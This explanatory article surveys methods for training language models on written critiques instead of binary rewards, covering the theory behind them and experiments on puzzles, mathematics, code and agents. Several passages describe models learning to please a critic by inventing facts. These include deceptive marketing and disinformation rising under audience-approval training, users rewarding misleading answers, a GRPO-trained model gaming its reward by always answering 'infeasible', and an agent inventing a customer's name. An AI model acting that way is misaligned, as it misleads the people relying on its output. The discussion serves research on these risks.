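# Written critiques as a training signal for language models: gains and side effects

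## How a model can be trained on written critiques

Training on written critiques is a family of methods for improving a language model with text that describes what is good or bad in its outputs. The more common approach uses only a verdict on whether each output was acceptable. Both approaches update the model's weights, but they differ in how much the trainer learns from each output and in how that information is used to update them.

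Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts that could follow a prompt. Someone who asks it twice for a sales pitch for a phone case will usually get two different pitches, because each is a separate draw. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. Later they fine-tune it by collecting a smaller set of texts and adjusting the weights to make those texts more probable.

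Good examples are expensive to write, so much of this later training uses feedback on the model's own outputs instead. A reward is a number attached to an output, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A preference label records which of two outputs a judge liked better. Pass-or-fail rewards and preference labels are both binary signals. A critique is text from a critic, which may be a person, another model, or a program such as a compiler that reports an error.

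### What the trainer learns from each

Suppose the model writes two pitches for a phone case. Pitch A has a lively opening and describes the case as "made from premium materials". Pitch B has a dull opening but mentions polycarbonate with a rubber edge. If a customer just picks B, the trainer doesn't know whether the material, the opening or the length decided it. If the customer also writes that A was "too vague about the material", the trainer knows which phrase failed and roughly what should replace it.

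Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is one of two standard methods that use only the verdict. The trainer samples several outputs, fine-tunes the model on the preferred one and discards the rest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used RFT as the standard method in a study of models that compete for customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, the model learns to imitate its own winning pitches, including any dull openings.

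The other method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. GRPO scores each attempt by taking its reward minus the average reward for a group of attempts at the same prompt. If one pitch in four earns a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful pitch scores +0.75 and each of the others scores −0.25. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives every token in an attempt the same score, so the lively opening of a failed pitch is penalized as much as its vague phrase. If all four pitches get a reward of 0, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

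A finer scoring scale only partly helps. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both might be converted to a score of 0.8, though they call for opposite fixes. However, people often write mixed or uncertain critiques ("I'm not sure, maybe try again?"). A written critique also can't go straight into the arithmetic that updates the model's weights, as a numerical reward can.

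### Four routes from critique to weights

Researchers have found four main ways around this problem. For the phone case, they differ in what the model is shown during training and what it learns to produce.

| Route | In view during training | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The request for a pitch | A revised pitch that names the material |
| Conditioning | The request and the critique "too vague about the material" | The original, vague pitch |
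| Feedback modelling | The request and the original pitch | The critique |
| Self-distillation | The request | Whatever the same model would write with the critique in view |

This form of conditioning trains the model to write a bad pitch so that it learns what the critique means. A user can later put a favourable critique in the same place and get a pitch to match.

### Revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known version of the revision approach, imitation learning from language feedback, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They hired annotators to describe the most important flaw in each model-written summary of a Reddit post. A model then used the critique to write five revisions of the summary and judged which one best incorporated it. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a model to produce the chosen revision from the post alone,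 so the critique affected this step only through the revision.

This method therefore requires a model that can act on criticism, and in early 2023 few could. In a test where models had to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The rate was 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion weights and about 1% for the smallest. Scheurer and colleagues used only the largest models after that.

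Their best system used both kinds of feedback. The model trained on revisions wrote 64 summaries of each post, and a second model, trained on preference labels, picked one. Human evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a high-quality human-written one about 50.8% of the time. The combination also did better than either kind of feedback alone.

### Conditioning

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on sequences in which a poor answer followed the word "Bad" and a better one followed the word "Good". At test time they prompted the model with "Good". Human raters preferred its summaries 45% of the time and those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences 31% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The researchers generated the feedback from ratings with fixed templates, so it was not really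 a critique and conveyed little more than whether an answer was good or bad.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, used feedback closer to free text in a method named ALT. They labelled outputs with short phrases on a five-step scale, for instance from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", trained the model on the labelled outputs, and then prompted it with the best label. On summaries, ALT matched PPO, an established reinforcement learning method, with around 20% of the training data. The method failed when the researchers replaced the labels with longer, unconstrained critiques from GPT-3.5. A judge model preferred the new summaries to the starting model's only 51% of the time, which is no detectable difference.

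A year later, Luo and colleagues had more success with free-form critiques. They placed each critique before the problem it concerned and trained the model to reproduce the response that had been critiqued. In further rounds, the model answered with a favourable critique in the prompt and then received a new critique of its answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the trained model scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a scathing critique. Before this training, the model scored 63.8%. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched GRPO.

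Those two scores show that in Luo and colleagues' experiment the bad behaviour mostly appeared when the prompt asked for it. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Reasons to Reject?* that conditioning trains the model on unsatisfactory responses and so risks making such responses more likely in general. But a model trained this way also moves toward whatever the critic praises, even when that hurts its performance on the task. When the favourable critiques in Luo and colleagues' experiment praised concision, the model's answers grew shorter from round to round and training became unstable, until the researchers filtered such praise out.

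### Feedback modelling

Training a model to predict the critique is the oldest of the four methods. Xu and colleagues trace it to 2016 research on dialogue systems, where it was called forward prediction. It is also the least obvious method, since it isn't clear why learning to write "too vague about the material" would help a model write better pitches. The usual answer is that the same weights produce both the pitch and the critique, so learning to recognize vagueness also changes how the model writes. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*.

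Xu and colleagues doubted that the skill would carry over, because the response comes before the critique, and their comparison of methods seemed to confirm this. They trained an already fine-tuned chat model, LLaMA2-chat-13b, on 1,317 critiques and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The chat model won 81% of these comparisons before training, 33% after forward prediction, 37% after conditioning, and 79% after training on revisions. Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained a model to write brief, coarse critiques of mathematics answers. Its average accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

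Later results suggest the opposite. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. The tasks were customer service for an airline and a retailer, and purchases in a simulated online shop. A critic model marked each wrong step, explained the mistake and supplied the correct action. Adding the explanation to the training text raised task success by an average of 8.4 percentage points over training on the correct action alone. One model's 27-point gain in the online shop pulls the average up, but all eight combinations of model and task improved. Training on the explanation without the correct action also led to higher success than training on the correct action alone.

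Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. The first is which text the model is trained to reproduce. Forward prediction, as Xu and colleagues implemented it, trains the model to reproduce every response as well as its critique, including bad responses. Zeng and colleagues show the model the mistake but do not train the model to repeat it, and Song and colleagues likewise train only on the words of the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The second difference is the quality of the critiques. Zeng and colleagues' critic could see reference solutions and grading criteria, and removing these lowered success by an average of 7.5 points in the three smaller models.

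El and Zou's text feedback (TFB) method combines RFT with feedback modelling. The model learns to imitate the winning pitch and to predict what each audience member thought of both pitches.

### Self-distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher, which is normally stronger. In self-distillation the two are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is the critique in its prompt.

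Hübotter and colleagues give a small example in which a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then recomputes the probability of each token in its first answer with the feedback in its context, without generating a new answer. Most tokens remain about as probable as before, but a few where the mistake occurs become much less probable. Training then shifts the model's probabilities without the feedback toward these new ones. In the phone example, "premium" would lose probability and the lively opening would keep it, a distinction GRPO cannot make.

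Xu and colleagues used a related method, contrastive unlikelihood training, in 2023. It scores the same response twice, once after the true critique and once after false praise. Tokens that are much more probable after the true critique are presumably the ones being criticized, so training lowers their probability and reinforces the other tokens. In the comparison above, this raised the chat model's win rate from 81% to 91%, the best result of any method they tried.

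In Song and colleagues' version, the model writes a second attempt after the critique and is then trained to produce that attempt directly, without the critique. This is close to revision, and they show that imitation learning from language feedback is a special case of their method that learns only from successful revisions. Their full method compares the reward for each second attempt with the average reward for the first attempts, so the model also learns from failed revisions.

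Cursor, which makes coding tools, reports that it trained its commercial model Composer 2.5 this way, by inserting a short hint at the point where the model could have done better and using the model with the hint as the teacher. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that Cursor did this because training on a long task that ends in a reward of zero may alter parts of the model's behaviour that were fine.

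A fifth method is to rewrite the prompt instead of changing the weights, for example by adding "state what the case is made of" to the instructions.

### Current practice and the two questions

Recent work tends to use feedback modelling and self-distillation, often alongside a binary signal. Luo and colleagues still use conditioning, and revision remains part of other methods, such as that of Zeng and colleagues, who add corrected actions to their critiques. Much training still discards the text. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), arranges methods by how far they compress a judgment, from keeping the whole critique to reducing it to a single number. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training models that judge other models, responds to the complaint that human critiques are scarce and that developers often turn the ones they have into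 numbers.

Because of that scarcity, the critic is now usually a model. Scheurer and colleagues paid people to write 5,000 critiques, and their data collection and human evaluations cost $40,000. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the critic, and Song and colleagues used a large Qwen model. El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini to simulate audience members, who compare two messages, write their thoughts and pick one.

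The effect of training on critiques depends a good deal on what the critic can know. A compiler's error message describes the program, whereas a customer's critique describes what would persuade the customer. Suppose a product description never mentions what a phone case is made of, and the customer criticizes the pitch as "too vague about the material". The model could satisfy the customer by inventing a material, so the critique would work as a training signal but the pitch would be false. El and Zou report that optimizing models for audience approval increased deceptive marketing and disinformation in most of their tests, but they found this with rejection fine-tuning (RFT) as well as with text feedback (TFB), so a rise over the baseline model is not enough to show that the text feedback caused it.

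Two questions remain: does training on written critiques produce a more successful model than training on a binary signal, and does it produce more misalignment? Misalignment here means misrepresentation, fabrication, coercion or encouragement of harm that the task did not ask for.

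## Theory: what a critique teaches that a yes-or-no signal does not

A language model that seldom succeeds learns little from rewards. A critique can make up much of the shortfall, at least in simplified models of training. The same mathematics also shows that the language model is learning to satisfy the critic.

### The cost of rare successes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by raising or lowering its weights. The gradient gives the direction and size of each weight's adjustment, and the trainer estimates it from the model's own attempts. In the simplest version, each attempt contributes its reward multiplied by a measure of how each weight affects the probability of that attempt. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, failures contribute nothing to the estimate.

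Song and colleagues calculate how many attempts a model needs to learn from a yes-or-no signal when a fraction e of its attempts succeeds. For any one component of the gradient, the average contribution is e times the average among successes, but the typical size of a contribution (its root mean square) is √e times the typical size among successes. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most √e. The number of attempts needed to find even the sign of that component grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is on the order of 1/e. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to learn which way to move along one component.

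The proof covers the simplest estimator, which does not subtract the group average as GRPO does. Subtracting it helps little when successes are this rare. At one success in 1,000, about 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and GRPO gives every attempt in those groups a score of zero.

More attempts give a better estimate of the gradient, but even an exact gradient barely moves the model along some combinations of weight changes, because these hardly affect the probability of any successful attempt. Song and colleagues call these combinations the low-signal subspace and prove an upper limit on how far reward-only training can move the model within it. Suppose a model makes sales only when the first line of the product description names the material. It learns from its successes to copy from the first line, but learns almost nothing about using details further down. If better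 pitches depend on those details, training plateaus.

### How much a critique can save

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) compare kinds of feedback by how many attempts they save. They study an agent that tries an action, reads text about it and tries again, without seeing its reward. The agent considers many hypotheses about the task and rules out those that the text contradicts. In their main example, the agent must find a hidden solution with L reasoning steps, each with S options.

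| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty, up to a constant | With 5 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

An agent that receives only a yes-or-no signal on its whole answer has to search every combination of steps. If it also learns where the first mistake is, it can solve one step at a time. If it is given the correction, it doesn't have to search within each step either.

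The measure of difficulty in the table is the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action could teach the agent something new. An action could do this if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but predict clearly different rewards for this one. The dimension is small when a little feedback reveals a lot about the reward.

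Xu, Nie and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, feedback is never harder to learn from than reward if it distinguishes between any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Real critiques can fail to do this. For example, a critic might describe a wrong proof only as "clearly laid out", which could equally describe a correct proof.

Their algorithm, HELiX, tries actions that look best under some surviving hypothesis, and stops exploring once a single action is best under all of them. They prove that its average loss per attempt, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of attempts grows. This is slow, since halving the guaranteed loss takes 16 times as many attempts. If the way the agent checks hypotheses has more structure, halving it takes only four times as many.

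These results assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. If the feedback is random text, the agent learns nothing from it and the dimension is infinite. The dimension is also infinite if the feedback names the best action but the rewards of the other actions could be anything. The agent can solve that task in one step, so the dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty. Most importantly for this subject, the agent learns by keeping the feedback in its context, so the theory measures the information in a critique but does not establish that a weight update can extract it.

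### Why predicting the critique might help

Song and colleagues address weight updates directly. Their version of feedback modelling adds a second term to ordinary reinforcement learning:

expected reward − λ × (average of −log p(critique | prompt, output))

The coefficient λ weights the second term. Every output with a critique contributes to that term, including failures that would provide no training signal under a 0-or-1 reward.

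To explain why this could improve the outputs, Song and colleagues use a simplified model that turns each prompt and output into a list of numbers, called a representation. The model uses the same representation to choose outputs and to predict critiques, so training it to predict critiques also affects which outputs it chooses.

They then calculate how far the representation moves within the low-signal subspace. After T steps, the expected squared distance is

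(step size × λ)² × (T × spread + T² × drift²)

Drift is the systematic difference between the critiques the model predicts and those the critic writes. Spread is the variation in the updates from one critique to the next. Drift dominates in a long run because its term grows with T². Spread matters more once the model has partly learned to imitate the critic and drift has shrunk.

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the outputs always come from the untrained model, although real training changes them. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, apart from a normalizing constant. The critiques must vary enough to push the representation in every direction of the low-signal subspace, which Song and colleagues call coverage. A separate assumption requires some drift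 within that subspace. The calculation evaluates every update at the starting weights, so it describes only the beginning of training.

Song and colleagues state that they do not prove any improvement in reward. None of the theorem's assumptions connects the critiques to the reward, so even critiques written at random could satisfy them and would then change the representation. The theorem therefore explains how critiques can change parts of a model that rewards do not, but whether the change is useful depends on the critic. This is a good reason to keep the reward term, as Song and colleagues do.

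### Deriving self-distillation

Self-distillation uses the critique in a more direct way, and its derivation is short. In Hübotter and colleagues' version, the loss measures how far apart the predictions of the student (without the critique) and the teacher (with it) are at each position in the student's output:

loss = sum over positions and possible tokens of p(token | prompt) × log[p(token | prompt) / p(token | prompt, critique)]

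Here "prompt" also includes the part of the output before the position. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The trainer adjusts only the student's probabilities and holds the teacher's fixed. If the teacher's could change too, training could reduce the loss by making them independent of the critique.

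Differentiating the KL divergence with respect to the weights gives two terms. One vanishes because the student's probabilities must always add up to 1. The other pushes the log-probability of each token up or down in proportion to

score = log[p(token | prompt, critique) / p(token | prompt)]

The trainer can score only the tokens the model wrote instead of adding up the scores of every possible token. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) prove in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that this gives the same gradient on average.

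In the phone example, the critique "too vague about the material" might change the probabilities for the word after "made from" as follows. The last column assumes that the pitch failed and one of the other three pitches in its group succeeded.

| Next word | Probability before the critique | Probability after the critique | Self-distillation score | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| premium | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.3 | −0.25 |
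| polycarbonate | 0.05 | 0.50 | +2.3 | none |
| anything else | 0.35 | 0.44 | +0.2 | none |

Unlike GRPO, self-distillation also scores words the model did not write, such as "polycarbonate". Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation still gave better results than GRPO in coding when they averaged these scores into one number per attempt, so the benefit does not come only from locating the mistake.

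Because the loss contains no reward, a model can learn from critiques before its first success, but it loses GRPO's guarantee that scores point, on average, toward higher expected reward. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores are biased because they depend on how the model interprets the critique. A weak model may misinterpret it, and a misleading critique may send a capable model in the wrong direction. They therefore also tried a weighted mixture of their scores and GRPO's, which helped their smallest model and slightly hurt the larger ones.

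### Which average to subtract

Song and colleagues keep the reward in their version of self-distillation. They score each revision by its reward minus an average, and the choice of average matters a great deal.

The usual baseline is the average reward of the revisions. If each revision succeeds with probability 0.95 and the trainer samples them in groups of eight, all eight succeed with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Every reward in such a group equals the average of 1, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing about its first attempts from that group. This happens more often as the critiques improve.

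The flaw is easy to miss because it barely changes the average update. With the appropriate statistical correction, subtracting the revisions' own average shrinks the expected gradient by only one eighth in groups of eight. But about two thirds of the groups contribute nothing, so the learning signal comes entirely from the remaining third.

Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead. If two of the eight first attempts succeeded, the average is 0.25. Each successful revision then scores +0.75, even if all eight revisions succeed, and each failed one scores −0.25. The scores shrink as the first attempts improve, and reach zero when the model no longer needs the critique. They are also zero if every attempt fails before and after the critique. Another option is to compare each revision with its own first attempt, but this is usually noisier and ignores every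 pair in which both succeed.

The statistical correction can make training unstable. The model wrote the revision with the critique in view, but the trainer wants to know how well the model would do without it. The exact correction multiplies each score by the probability of the revision without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. These ratios multiply across tokens. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less probable without the critique, the revision counts for about 0.00004 of its normal weight, and a few revisions with large ratios dominate the update. Song and colleagues drop the correction and accept some bias to keep training stable, so the proof that their scores follow the expected reward does not strictly cover the method they use.

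### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, question whether self-distillation improves a model even if the critique produces a better teacher. They construct a case with three possible outputs in which it makes the model worse. The last two columns in the table give the initial rate of change in each output's probability for a small, idealized training step, first under the KL loss and then under the alternative they propose.

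| Output | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with KL loss | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Expected reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The teacher has the higher expected reward, but training the student to match it lowers the student's reward at first. The KL loss concentrates on the mediocre output, where the student's probability is nine times the teacher's. Training shifts most of the probability removed from that output to the bad one, because the size of each output's change also depends on its current probability, and the excellent output starts at only 0.05.

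Agrawal and colleagues also object that self-distillation, as Hübotter and colleagues implement it, can fail to penalize an early word that leads to a bad result. This is because the method compares student and teacher one token at a time and takes the preceding text as given. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that chooses a, b or c and then chooses again. The reward is 1 if the first choice is b and 0 otherwise.

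At the first choice, the student and teacher both give each option a probability of 1/3, so a token-by-token comparison shows no difference to correct. At the second choice, their probabilities differ only if the first choice was a. The teacher then gives b and c probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.02, but the student's design forces it to give them equal probability, so training cannot remove the difference. Token-by-token training doesn't change the first choice, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient also penalizes the first choice for the later difference it leads to. This lowers the probability of a to 1/5 and raises that of b to 2/5, so the expected reward rises to 2/5.

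This proves that token-by-token credit can converge to a worse policy, but the example is rather fragile. The teacher has an expected reward of only 1/3, so the student does better by avoiding a situation where it can't copy the teacher, and b happens to be one of the alternatives. If the reward were for choosing a instead, training with the full gradient would end at 1/5, while token-by-token training would still end at 1/3. Training on the original reward alone could approach 1/2, the most this student can achieve.

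DistIL, the remedy from Agrawal and colleagues, makes two changes. It replaces the KL loss with cross-entropy, which averages −log p(token | prompt) over the teacher's probabilities rather than the student's. A small idealized step then moves the student directly toward the teacher, so the expected reward rises in proportion to the teacher's advantage, as in the last column of the table. DistIL also adds the cross-entropy at later tokens to each earlier token's score, which penalizes early choices for what follows. Because cross-entropy requires only samples from the teacher, a person or an outside model could be the teacher.

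The guarantee of improvement applies to the first change. It assumes that the teacher is better than the student, that the student can move in the teacher's direction, and that the distribution of partial outputs stays fixed, so it ignores how early choices affect later ones. A separate theorem allows that distribution to change and shows that the student's shortfall relative to the teacher shrinks over repeated rounds, again under idealized updates.

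DistIL does not solve the two-step problem that motivates it. Cross-entropy includes the teacher's uncertainty as well as its disagreement with the student. After *b* or *c*, the teacher chooses at random among three options, so the cross-entropy is about 1.10. After *a*, the student can reduce it to about 1.08. Minimizing the total therefore makes the student very slightly more likely to choose *a*, and the expected reward ends just below 1/3. DistIL still did better than earlier self-distillation methods in most of its benchmark tests, so this toy problem may predict little about its performance in practice.

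### Whose reward the model learns

All of these guarantees are stated in terms of a reward, but a person who criticizes an answer in conversation never specifies one. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that self-distillation implicitly maximizes the user's unstated reward. Their derivation treats the user's next message as the critique and makes two assumptions.

The first assumption is about the user, who is more likely to send messages with a higher reward:

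p(message | prompt, answer) is proportional to p(message | prompt) × exp(reward)

The second is that the model uses the message as Bayes' rule would prescribe, by favouring answers that make the message more likely:

p(answer | prompt, message) is proportional to p(answer | prompt) × p(message | prompt, answer)

Substituting the first into the second gives the self-distillation score for a whole answer. Averaged over the messages the user might send, it is

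score = user's reward for the answer − log Z

The term Z makes the probabilities of the user's possible messages add up to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that raising the score raises the user's reward, up to this normalization. They call both assumptions idealized and note that a language model does not literally apply Bayes' rule.

The normalization weakens the result more than the phrase suggests, because Z depends on the answer. Suppose that, whatever message follows, one answer gives the user a reward of 1 and another gives 0. The user prefers the first, but log Z is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so both score zero. On these assumptions, the average score measures how much an answer changes what the user is likely to say next, which is related to satisfaction but isn't the same thing. The proposition is better read as an explanation of where the training signal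 comes from than as a proof that users end up happier.

On that account, the method trains the model toward whatever the critic wants. In the phone example, "polycarbonate" scores +2.3 because the word answers the customer's complaint. The score would be the same if the case were made of silicone, unless the prompt gave the model a reason to avoid the claim. The derivation does not require the critic to be truthful or to know the facts. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users may reward "evasive, misleading, or policy-violating responses", and that their method does not by itself distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones. The method handles irrelevant messages better. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the scores for the email were close to zero.

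The theorem of Xu, Nie and colleagues does not rule this out either. If the reward is a sale, a critique can be unbiased in their sense and still help the model find persuasive pitches in fewer attempts, whether or not the pitches are true.

A binary signal has the same weakness, because a customer can choose a false pitch without giving a reason. But training on choices alone reinforces an invented material only after the model has invented one and won the sale, whereas a critique that asks for the material can make an invention more likely before the model has ever tried it. One possible safeguard is to include a reward based on a fact check. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest another, which is to put principles in the teacher's prompt alongside the user's message, so that the model interprets the message in light of them.

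## Experiments on puzzles, mathematics, code and writing

In experiments, training with critiques usually works better than training with a bare reward, but the margin ranges from less than two percentage points to more than 50. The largest gains are on tasks that the baseline model almost never solved, as the theory predicts. The results also depend on what the critic knows and on how the training method uses the critiques.

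### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

Song and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on critiques from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The critic read each problem and the model's attempt, without a reference answer, and wrote up to 200 words about the mistakes and how to fix them. The model then tried again. The table gives results for first attempts after training, made without a critique.

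| Test | Baseline model | GRPO | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Short stories (score out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out from five islanders' statements which of them always lie. In Binary Matrix, it has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, a route around obstacles. MATH500 and AIME 2024 are sets of competition problems, and for these two rows the model trained on DAPO, a separate collection of 17,000 problems. A language model judged the stories, so the last row shows only that this judge scored them higher.

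The puzzle gains are far too large to be noise, even with only 200 test puzzles per task. The gains in mathematics are much smaller, and three percentage points on AIME 2024 is only about one more correct answer in 30. The baseline model solved these problems about as rarely as it solved the puzzles, so its low success rate can't fully explain where critiques help. Song and colleagues suggest that the gains are larger when the test closely resembles the training tasks, as it does for the puzzles. The choice of training problems also matters. After training on DeepMath, a harder collection, feedback modelling reached 63.6% on MATH500, compared with 55.8% for GRPO.

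In Shortest Path, a critique can help a model stop defaulting to one answer. Under GRPO, the model ended up answering "infeasible" for every grid. This earned a reward whenever a grid had no route, and the final score of 38.5% may be little more than the share of such grids. In one example from training with critiques, the model gave the same answer for a grid that had a route. The critic pointed out a legal move that the model had overlooked, and the second attempt succeeded.

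### What the words add

The models trained on critiques also made second attempts and processed more text, so the table does not prove that the content of the critiques mattered. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct, and kept the rest of the self-distillation procedure the same. Accuracy on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500 was lower without the full critiques, for first and second attempts. This is the study's most direct evidence that the content of the critiques helps. However, the researchers report the results only as learning curves for these two tasks, and they did not run the test for feedback modelling.

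Showing the model critiques during training does not reliably improve its first attempts. In another comparison, the model saw the critique, revised its answer and received GRPO rewards for both attempts, but no part of the training taught it to apply the critique's lesson on the first attempt. On Knights and Knaves, second attempts reached 63.6%, while first attempts reached only 35.2%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. First attempts on MATH500 also barely changed. The model had learned to use critiques but not to answer much better without them. Binary Matrix was an exception, with first attempts reaching 95.0%. Most of self-distillation's apparent advantage on that puzzle therefore disappears in this stronger comparison.

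Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on code, where the critic was a program that reported errors and failed tests. They trained Qwen3-8B and measured its accuracy on 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The baseline model scored 27.9%, compared with 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

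Not all of that gain comes from the error messages. If any of the model's attempts at a problem had succeeded, the teacher's prompt included that solution as well. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two ingredients in shorter training runs:

| In the teacher's prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
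| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

When the teacher had only error messages, the model did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, but adding error messages to a correct solution raised the score by 5.7 points. Some of the advantage must also come from self-distillation itself, because on science questions and tool use, where the model received no written feedback, self-distillation from its own correct answers averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO.

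*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer comparison between a written diagnosis and the outcome alone. The study trained agents to handle customer service for a retailer and to buy products in a simulated online shop. In its method, HINT, the model reads the whole record and outcome of each of its own attempts, then writes a short diagnosis of each step. The teacher then rescores each step with the diagnosis in view. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

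| Training | Customer service | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| Teacher sees only the final outcome | 28.2% | 33.9% |
| Teacher sees only the immediate reply to the step | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| Teacher sees only the diagnosis | 33.9% | 63.1% |
| Teacher sees all three (HINT) | 34.9% | 68.8% |

With the training method held fixed, using the diagnosis improved results much more than using the outcome, especially in the online shop. HINT's lead over GRPO is modest, and in customer service it is only 1.7 points on 115 test tasks. But HINT led in all six combinations of task and model size, and it used one attempt per task during training, compared with eight for GRPO.

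The diagnosis helps by directing the correction at the actual mistake. In one example, an agent that should have asked for a customer's name invented one and used it to look up an account. The system replied only that it had found no such user. A teacher that saw this reply mostly corrected the invented name, while a teacher that saw the diagnosis mostly corrected the decision to use the lookup tool. Across all the steps where the agent chose the wrong tool, 2.2% of the correction fell on the tool's name when the teacher saw the reply, compared with 37.6% when it saw the diagnosis.

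The same diagnoses were less useful in other forms. When Liu and colleagues reduced each one to a numerical reward for the step, the success rate was 31.4% in customer service and 60.1% in the shop. When they trained the model to imitate the critic's corrected actions, the rates were 29.1% and 46.7%. Imitation copies the critic's errors, which were common. One of the researchers checked 75 diagnoses and judged about a third of them wrong or useless. Bad diagnoses seem to do less harm in self-distillation because they only shift some of the teacher's probabilities and don't give the model a text to copy.

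### Hard problems, weak models and too much information

The theory implies that a model can learn from critiques before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine contest problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training the model separately on each. Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept past feedback in context. The teacher's initial success rate after reading one error message was below 1% on almost all of the hard problems, so the improvement came from many small corrections.

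Weaker models benefit less from self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues found that it outperformed GRPO by a wide margin on the larger Qwen3 models, but only slightly on the smaller ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger models.

Giving the teacher more information can also lower performance. Liu and colleagues gave it a complete successful attempt at the same task, produced by another model. Success rates fell below the baseline, to 22.5% in customer service and 17.4% in the shop, and a larger model with 30 billion weights also got worse. They think the teacher rewards the student for matching the demonstration even when the student's situation differs. For example, the demonstration might continue with a refund when the student has not yet identified the customer. In the coding experiment,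 correct solutions helped, probably because each problem required a single answer and the model had written the solutions itself.

### Using critiques to train the judge

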